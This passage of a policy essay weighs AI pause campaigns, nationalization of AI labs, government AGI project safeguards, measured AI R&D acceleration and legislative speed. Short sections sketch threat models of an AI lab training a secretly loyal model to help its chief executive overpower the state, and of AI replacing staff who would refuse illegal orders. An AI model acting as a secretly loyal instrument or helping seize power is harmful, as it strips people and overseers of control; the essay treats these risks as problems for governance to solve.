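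Campaigners for a pause usually make a simpler argument. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, says that when you are racing toward a cliff, "you hit the brakes". *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment*, an essay published that month, urges voters and their representatives to take power from AI companies immediately.

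Part of this argument doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. The campaigners think a few companies have no right to take such a risk on everyone's behalf, and a company can't answer that by showing that it is careful. In their slogans, the campaigners say much less about how to use the time they would gain, and a plan like Kokotajlo's would be useful to them there.

### Whom the rules would serve

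In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry or its biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Safety rules can favor large companies. A $10 million safety audit is a negligible expense for a company with tens of billions in revenue, but it could put a startup out of business. If the law also required a license, the officials granting it would probably rely on the established companies for expertise.

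One reply is that lawmakers can limit rules to the largest training runs, which startups can't afford anyway. Another is that some of the rules under discussion would hurt the leading companies most. A halt would take away the product investors are paying for, and Plan A would make those companies publish their methods so that others could catch up.

Sacks's charge is stronger against a middle course, in which today's leading companies keep building under license and everyone else needs permission to join them. Even *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which favors new rules, warns against creating a regulator that could be misused to concentrate power in a few companies. Plan A has some of the same problem, because it would ban new advanced models that anyone can download and run. A rule that a company supports for selfish reasons may still be right, but its details deserve a close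 reading.

### Whether a ban can define superintelligence

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The vagueness matters because an engineer would want to know in advance whether a model counted, and breaking the ban could mean up to 20 years in prison, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

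Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, repeats the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. This is a good argument for having a regulator decide borderline cases, but a less convincing one for sending people to prison over them.

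Lawmakers could instead regulate something they can measure. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's temporary pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is ten times the limit in the MIRI treaty. A developer can calculate how much computing a system will use before training starts. But computing is only a proxy for danger, and the limit would have to be lowered regularly as algorithms improved. A workable law would probably use a computing limit to decide which models need review and leave experts to judge what those models can do.

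### What the nuclear freeze campaign achieved

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called on the US and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like a halt on AI, her proposal would have required both rivals to stop together, and it was easy to understand. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. That autumn, voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149.

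The resolution wasn't binding, and the Senate rejected a freeze later that year. President Ronald Reagan opposed the idea throughout. In late 1983 the US began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and a year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. The US and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze.

The campaign probably changed what Reagan thought he had to offer the public. In 1982 he opened talks on reducing long-range nuclear weapons and began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which for those weapons went further than a freeze. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit. Others credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or Reagan's military buildup,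 and these causes are hard to separate. A reasonable guess is that the campaign made arms control politically attractive, but that a treaty also required a willing Soviet leader.

A campaign on AI might have much less time than the nuclear campaign did. Seven years passed between Forsberg's proposal and the treaty, and a rapid AI transition could be over in one. Nuclear deals were also easier to check because both countries could count missile silos from space, while most of the equipment for checking an AI deal still has to be built. A campaign that started early enough could give a president a reason to want a deal, but it would be much safer to have the monitoring equipment ready before that happens.

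## The case that national security bodies will take control

American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government doesn't let any of them own a finished one. People who expect national security bodies to take control of AI think officials will treat it the same way once they believe a lead of a few months could decide a war. If they are right, the most important decisions will move to the president, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, however careful company leaders are and whatever laws Congress has passed.

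### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the army wouldn't necessarily employ the researchers. The leading AI companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

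Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond late and clumsily, then move very fast. His main example is Covid-19, which many officials dismissed until March 2020. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also started slowly. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for research, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

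His deadline hasn't passed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post that grades his predictions, marked this one "open" in mid-2026 because security officials were becoming more involved but no project existed. That October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still calling for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

According to the scorecard, he was also wrong to expect openly available models to fade and secret American methods to give the US a durable advantage. By 2026, leading Chinese models were only three to six months behind. This weakens his case for a project, since locking down American research would delay China by months rather than shut it out. But even a few months could be very valuable in a rapid transition.

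### Control without ownership

People who predict soft nationalization agree with Aschenbrenner that the state will want control, but they doubt it will take the companies over. Most American officials think private competition is why the US leads in AI, and they wouldn't want to lose that. Microsoft, Google and Meta are also worth over a trillion dollars each, and their AI work is tied into the rest of their businesses. Most importantly, the government can get nearly everything it wants without owning anything. It has many levers, and most of them come in lighter and heavier versions:

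| Area | A light lever | A heavy lever |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A permanent government liaison at the company | Government appointment of executives |
| Research | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a certain size |
| Customers | Identity checks on buyers | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Computing power | A register of chips | Government ownership of the largest data centers |
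| Staff | Security clearances | Government employment of key researchers |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A full buyout |

Officials would take stronger measures as their worries grew. If foreign governments lured away hundreds of researchers with enormous salaries, officials might restrict researchers' travel and post liaisons at AI companies. If China then developed drone swarms that threatened the military balance, officials might demand board seats and make companies work on military AI. They would probably buy a company outright only in an extreme case, such as a startup whose AI made it easy to design viruses that target one ethnic group.

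The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article from 2026, describes a similar escalation. Officials first demand to see what companies are building, then make some training runs and releases conditional on their approval, and later draw the companies into classified military work. They consider a takeover only if all of this fails or a crisis intervenes. The article argues that soft nationalization has already begun, and its evidence includes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Partial ownership may be coming too. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

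One objection to these reasons for doubting a full takeover is that AI is unlike other industries, because a government truly frightened of superintelligence would find the money and change the law. The usual reply is that officials want control of particular things, such as who can use a model for hacking, and ownership would add little to that control. They would also become frightened gradually, over perhaps two to five years, and would try lighter measures first.

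That reply is much weaker if the transition is rapid. If AI went from human-level research to far beyond it in only six months, officials couldn't work their way up from liaisons to board seats. They would mostly have to rely on what they had already set up. A liaison who had spent two years at a company could tell the White House what was happening there, whereas an official who arrived mid-transition would first have to learn whom to ask.

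### Informal power

Officials might gain a lot of control over frontier AI developers without using any formal powers. Two of them could visit each developer and say that their bosses would like to follow its progress. They would add that this was unofficial and that it would be a shame to have to involve Congress or the president. As AI became more capable, they could come back more often and ask for more.

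An AI company would have good reasons to cooperate with the government. Laws on exporting military technology are broad, and officials could threaten to apply them to the company's models. A government in a crisis can also write new laws. The officials who approach the company would probably come from the security side of government, where people's job is to think about the balance of power and they may see how AI affects it before elected politicians do.

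Something like this may already be happening. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave companies a voluntary way to show officials their models before release. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe officials expect early access whether or not a rule requires it.

Still, seeing a model before its release gives a national security body much less control than deciding whether the company may use it to build the next one. Informal power also depends on knowing what to ask for. A company could cooperate with officials and answer every question truthfully without ever mentioning that its newest model had taken over most of the research.

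### What could prevent a takeover

Officials might not understand what is happening until it is too late. Aschenbrenner himself isn't sure whether the government will notice a couple of years ahead or only in the middle of an intelligence explosion. One reply is that the evidence will be hard to miss. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But this mainly suggests that officials understand AI as a tool for hacking, and they could be very good at using it that way without seeing why it matters that a model is training its successor.

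A takeover could also ruin the company. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, imagines the government forcing a company to remove a model's refusals to help with surveillance and automated killing. The staff do the work, but they stop staying late. Three or four key researchers leave within a month, and replacing them slows down everyone else. Investors lose confidence, and the company can't pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government bails it out in exchange for board seats, which bring more paperwork and security clearances. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

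These companies owe much of their success to knowledge that their staff have never written down, so a government can't seize it. Buying it is difficult too. Meta hired leading researchers from rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still hadn't caught up in early 2026.

But automated AI R&D would remove much of this protection. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure. A company where 15 executives oversee automated research would be much more like an ordinary defense contractor. jhallard suggests that the government could wait for this to happen, and calls this approach "nationalization by patience". In a rapid transition the wait might be short, and staff leverage would be at its lowest when the state had the most reason to step in.

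The law is another obstacle. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and a leading AI company would be very expensive to take over. The Constitution also limits what a president can do alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them.

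Truman acted without Congress, so a seizure that Congress had approved would be easier to defend in court. A president might also avoid seizing anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the president reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though whether the law allows this is disputed. A court case as quick as Truman's, which took eight weeks, could still last for a large part of a rapid transition. Unless a judge suspended the order at once, the government might make the important decisions before it lost.

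### Whether a company could outgrow the state

The leading company might also become too powerful for the government to coerce. Today the top few companies are within months of one another. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. The leader's AI could then be far beyond anything its rivals or the government had.

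If the company sold that AI to the government, the police and the military might come to depend on it, with no comparable system to check it against. The company could have trained it to be secretly loyal to the chief executive. If the company kept the AI to itself, it might use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Aschenbrenner thinks chief executives could become able to overthrow the government, and they wouldn't need their employees' help because AI would have replaced most of the staff. He sees this as a reason for the state to take control early.

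The main reply to the risk of a company outgrowing the state is that the company's leaders and many of its data centers are in the United States, where officials can arrest people and cut off electricity. To escape, the company would have to go from ordinary to overwhelming power before the government acted, which would take a very fast transition or very inattentive officials. This reply is good for the early months but weakens with every month the government waits, so the risk is a strong argument against delaying nationalization.

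Lawmakers could reduce this risk without a government takeover. They could require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company had a secret advantage. They could also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. Outsiders would have to check compliance with either rule. The first rule would also shrink the leading company's head start, leaving less time for alignment work.

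### Whether state control would be safer

The case for state control starts with the risk that foreign spies will steal AI models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can't easily check this, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the research organization RAND has also concluded that companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined state without government help. If a spy steals a model, it no longer matters how carefully the company tested it, because the thief can run it without any safeguards.

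A single project would also end the race between American companies. Suppose the top two are one month apart and the best Chinese company is seven months behind the leader. On its own, the leader could spend one month on extra safety work. If the American companies merged, they could spend nearly seven, provided nobody stole the model. They could also stop at a dangerous capability without worrying that a less careful American company would carry on.

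However, a government with that seven-month lead might refuse to use it for safety work. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and a project with that mission would be under great pressure to use its whole lead to win. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken estimates of German progress had made their work less cautious. They had gone ahead with the first test despite what they saw as a small risk of igniting the atmosphere.

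*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays, argues that he gives too little thought to a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. On this view, treating AI as a matter of national security is itself dangerous. A president who believes the country's survival depends on beating China will find it hard to accept that the best model has failed a safety test.

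Secrecy is a further problem. Few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Truman learned its purpose only after he became president. Classifying AI research would make it harder to steal but would rule out the transparency that the AI Futures Project wants, so independent researchers couldn't catch the government project's mistakes.

A national project would also give very few people enormous power. Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power, and that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long prevented this. He has far less faith in AI companies' special arrangements for governing themselves, which he says failed the first time they were tested. But a general's refusal works because a president needs people to carry out orders. If AI systems could carry them out instead, and the project had trained those systems to obey the president,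 a refusal would accomplish much less.

Partial ownership creates a milder conflict. Kalash warns against a government being a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once, and proposes holding any stake in a separate fund with limited voting rights. Without such a separation, an official who ordered a company to stop training would also reduce the value of the government's shares.

Better security is the most convincing advantage of state control, but the government could provide much of it without running the research. Intelligence agencies could vet staff and guard data centers while the companies stayed independent. Ending the race between domestic companies is harder without taking control, though a law that made them all pause at the same point would do much to end it. The case for a single government project is therefore strongest if there is no time left to pass such a law.

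### What a government project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralize AGI development. She asks what would make such a project less dangerous, and proposes seven features:

1. **Fast reporting.** Staff report at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a danger list. Urgent warnings go straight to the president.
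2. **Emergency pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt.
3. **A board with legal powers.** Congress gives a board of civilian technical experts the authority to block the training or internal use of a model.
4. **Auditors and a risk team.** The auditors check whether the project follows its own rules. The risk team does nothing but estimate the chance of catastrophe.
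5. **An intelligence and crisis office.** It tracks foreign projects and plans for events such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup from inside the project. It is separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster.
6. **Verification research.** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to slow down.
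7. **Limits on automated research.** The project decides in advance how much authority AI systems may have and how far they may speed up the work.

The last feature matters most in a rapid transition. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking to keep up, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

She would also make the technical staff present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that going ahead is safe. They would present one before training a model, after the main training, before using it internally, and before giving it more access. The board could approve each step only by a supermajority. But nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She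 says it should be prepared to do so.

This is hard to reconcile with a government's reasons for starting the project. A president who had spent trillions of dollars to beat China would have to accept a board's decision to stop. Legal powers would make the board harder to ignore, but Congress would have to grant them before the board's first unpopular decision.

### How China compares

The Chinese government already has far more power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones. It registers their models, sets rules for their data, buys their services and influences who gets computing power. The Cairo Review argues that this makes a formal takeover less likely, because Beijing can usually get what it wants without one. It calls this "state steering".

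Beijing also has reasons not to take over AI companies. It wants AI to spread through the economy, which requires companies that can attract talented engineers and let them experiment. If it seized a leading developer, the best researchers might leave, as they might in the United States. China faces much weaker legal obstacles to a seizure, so its restraint is good evidence that control without ownership appeals to governments for practical as well as legal reasons.

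Beijing might go further if a company resisted its guidance on military work, if war broke out over Taiwan, or if an American company made a breakthrough that China couldn't match. Even then, it would probably start with stricter licenses and direct orders.

Closer state control doesn't necessarily mean closer military ties. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. The two systems also tend to fail differently. China could gradually stifle its companies with supervision, while the US could leave its companies alone until a crisis and then intervene hastily with improvised legal powers.

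Each government can also misread the other. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will put its security goals ahead of a company's safety commitments. American analysts often assume that Beijing has effectively nationalized its AI companies. If both governments respond by tightening control over their own companies, each will seem to confirm the other's fears, and a company that wants to slow down will find it harder to get permission.

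## How much time there would be, and how fast law can move

The case that companies would control safety outcomes is strongest if the transition takes only a few months, and the case that legislation would is strongest if it takes years. Forecasters estimate the length of the transition either by extrapolating from past progress or by measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research.

### Forecasts and measurements

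In February 2025 Greenblatt estimated how much algorithmic progress there would be in the first year after AI took over all the research at an AI company. His median was five to six orders of magnitude, which means that developers could get the same capability with 100,000 to a million times less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability usually falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Greenblatt's figure would therefore amount to between 10 and 13 years of progress at the slowest of these rates, and about three years at the fastest.

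Greenblatt was very unsure of this. His middle guess was that research would go about 20 times faster for between a few months and a few years. But he thought there was about a one in four chance that it would barely speed up, most likely because all the AI researchers would be waiting for the same chips.

The AI Futures Project relies more on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, which it has called the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. In its Plan A scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments delay it.

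By late 2026 there was also some direct evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the feedback loop inside a company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to the passages quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

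The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly through AI helping researchers rather than working alone. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

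The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

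Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, guessing in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a person can write code much faster without the company making progress much faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of such a gain. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy for them to work without it but get four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point.

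Even if AI really doubled the pace of research, that wouldn't show that the feedback loops could sustain themselves. The pace could double and then level off, for example, if each new model helped researchers less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loops were not yet strong enough to do so.

Still, the results surprised some careful forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which is the assumption skeptics doubt most.

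### The skeptics' case

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have mistaken performance on benchmarks for the ability to do real work. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so it leaves out most of what makes a real job difficult. He thinks data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks inside those companies than the forecasts imply. He also finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

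OpenAI's own figures give him some support. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A year earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already completed half of METR's tasks that take a person nearly five hours. OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

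People also still seem to be better than AI at deciding what is worth doing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls poor performance on open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether AI must overcome this bottleneck before it can improve itself.

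If Naam is right, ordinary politics may have time to work. Lawmakers could pass modest rules, see how companies respond and fix the mistakes, without having to predict in 2027 what AI will look like in 2035.

But the same OpenAI figures can support the opposite view. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from only 23% in March. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. More importantly, AI doesn't have to work alone to speed up research. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI assisting people, so the pace of progress could have doubled even if Naam is right about how little AI can do by itself.

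His better argument against METR is that its estimate also relies on benchmarks. If companies have become good mainly at training models for tasks a computer can mark, the models' scores could rise twice as fast while their usefulness for research rises much less. The evidence so far supports a real speed-up at one company, but it doesn't show that months of ordinary research will soon take days.

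### How long AI laws have taken

Recent AI laws have taken between one and five years to go from a first draft to enforceable duties:

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | When its duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
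| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | Independent audits from 2028 |

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and they became a central dispute after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies' first duties under these rules began a year after the law entered into force, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

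California's SB 53 was much faster, taking effect a year after it was introduced. But it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which a state senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California took almost two years. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run. A law that gave officials that power would face more opposition, so California's one year is probably an optimistic estimate of how quickly lawmakers could pass one.

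Congress would have to start soon to affect a transition on Todd's timetable. A federal bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in January 2028, just after his date for nearly full automation.

### How quickly Congress can act in an emergency

Congress has sometimes moved far faster than this. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The 2008 bank rescue became law 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, even though the House rejected the first version. In March 2020, President Trump signed the CARES Act, a package of about $2 trillion, two weeks after declaring a national emergency over Covid-19.

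These laws passed quickly partly because existing departments could carry them out. The bank rescue gave the Treasury up to $700 billion and broad discretion over how to use it. The Treasury originally planned to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the signing it had decided to put money directly into banks instead. Congress could pass the law without knowing the right approach because it could leave that choice to officials who already understood banks.

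An emergency law on AI could work in a similar way if some department had the experts and information to use the power well. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would create such a power before an emergency. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress had already passed the bill when a crisis began, the delay would be the time the Secretary took to decide. However, a model that does more of the research each week may never look like an imminent catastrophe, and its developer could use that argument to challenge a suspension in court.

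Suppose a transition lasted six months and began with an alarming public incident. A law passed as quickly as the Patriot Act could be in place by the end of the second month, leaving four months in which it might help. One that took as long as SB 53 would come six months too late. In a two-year transition, SB 53's pace would be fast enough, while the RAISE Act's 22 months would use up nearly all of the time. The EU's pace would be fast enough only if the skeptics were right.

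Passing an emergency law also requires an emergency that people can see. The 18 days for the bank rescue don't include the more than a year of trouble in the mortgage market that came first, when Congress saw much less reason to act. If AI research sped up steadily inside companies and nothing went visibly wrong, Congress might never begin work on an emergency law.

### What could change before the Illinois audits

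AI might advance a long way between the passage of a law and the start of its safety checks. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, but its independent audits don't start until 2028, about 18 months later.

METR times people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Among recent models, that length has doubled about every four months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original results. At the four-month rate, it would double 4.5 times in eighteen months, an increase of about 23-fold. So if models could do tasks that take a person one working day when the governor signed the bill, models in early 2028 could do tasks that take about 23 working days, or roughly a month of full-time work.

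The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models but also considers a return to the older figure of seven months. Over 18 months, time horizons would grow about 35-fold at the faster rate and about 6-fold at the slower one.

This doesn't mean that AI would be 23 times as capable, or that research would go 23 times faster. The tasks are mostly software engineering, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how readers stretch the results into claims about knowledge work in general. Success half the time is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. The Decoder reported that raising the standard to 80% cut the task length for Claude Opus 4.5 from nearly five hours to 27 minutes. A long task also isn't necessarily dangerous, since a model could spend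 the equivalent of a month updating old software without learning anything useful for building its successor.

Audits in 2028 would still be of some use, since auditors would examine the models that existed then. But if a company built a new model every four months, it could build four before the first audit, and each could help build the next.

### When restraint would stop working

So far the comparison has assumed that a late law would still work once it was in force. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, thinks that it might not. *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, asks what would happen if major governments decided that AI had become too dangerous and wanted to stop its development. He identifies 15 developments that could make this much harder or impossible, including these:

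| Development | Why it would weaken a late law | Whether governments could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to unknown sites | Inspectors couldn't tell whether someone was training a banned model | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train a model across many small sites | Monitoring large data centers would no longer be enough | With difficulty |
| Algorithms keep improving | Dangerous models would need less computing power than the law allows | Almost impossible |
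| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody could prove that every copy was gone | Almost impossible |
| Such a model leaks, or its developer releases it | People could run it on small, unmonitored clusters | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and businesses would oppose restrictions | With difficulty |
| Major powers refuse inspections | No country could be sure that its rivals had stopped | Yes |

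Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. So governments mainly have to watch large data centers before a dangerous model exists, but afterward they may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve this. A trained model is a file, and the largest openly available ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training. Even an honest company couldn't prove to China, or to its own government, that it had deleted them all.

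Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it can't do great harm itself, as long as it can substantially help to build one that can. He argues that automated AI R&D could produce a dangerous model quickly and would also undermine one way to stop further progress. Today, relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, so a government could interview them regularly and notice if many disappeared into a secret project. If AI could do their work, tracking these people would accomplish much less.

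Fast algorithmic progress would also weaken limits on computing power. Suppose lawmakers want to prevent a model that takes 100 times as much computing power as their proposed limit allows. If algorithms get 3 times more efficient each year, developers could fit the model under the limit in a little over four years. At 60 times a year, they could do it in about 13 months, and at Greenblatt's median rate after full automation, in four or five months if progress were steady. The limit could therefore allow the model by the time it took effect, even if it seemed strict when Congress began debating it.

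### Why nobody may notice the deadline

Barnett doesn't give a date for the point of no return, and he doubts that anyone could. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Developers can't predict a model's exact capabilities before training it, and researchers can't reliably measure whether it could drive dangerous AI research by itself. Governments might not find out that they had passed the point until afterward.

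Experts can disagree about whether a company crossed a threshold months earlier, even when the threshold was written down in advance and they have unusual access to the data. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. But in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so this was not a point of no return.

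Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. One problem is that an invisible deadline can justify acting at any time, including in 2023. He also assumes governments would want to be very sure nobody was breaking the rules. A government content with safety reports and lawsuits against careless companies would lose much less from untracked chips.

His proposals are modest enough to withstand both objections. He would require new AI chips to report their location to work, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and make companies disclose their models' capabilities to the government. He would also have governments pay for technology to detect whether a data center is training a model or only running one. None of this would halt AI development. If the skeptics are right, governments would have spent some money and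 inconvenienced some chip buyers. But without these preparations, a government that wanted a halt might be unable to enforce one.

### What would settle the question of time

The most useful missing evidence is a controlled experiment measuring how much faster the same researchers finish real projects with AI than without it. Benchmarks and staff polls can't show this. METR says such a study would be extremely informative but hard to organize, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. One difficulty is that companies would have to take AI tools away from some of their most expensive staff. When OpenAI's researchers were asked in a survey how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the tools for three months, the median answer was 30%.

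Comparable figures from every frontier developer would help too. OpenAI's version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The research group Epoch AI puts the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The periods differ, but OpenAI's acceleration looks modest compared with the near doubling at Anthropic. Either Anthropic has found a much better way to use AI in research, or some of its acceleration comes from how it measures progress and the earlier period it compares against.

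The clearest test is whether the speed-up keeps growing. Skeptics would find it hard to maintain that the feedback loop was weak if Anthropic's pace went from twice the old rate to four times by late 2027 without a jump in computing power or staff. Better results on open-ended research would also count against them, especially if METR's staff began using tests that AI had designed. Their case would be much stronger if the pace stayed at about twice the old rate while AI did more and more of the work.

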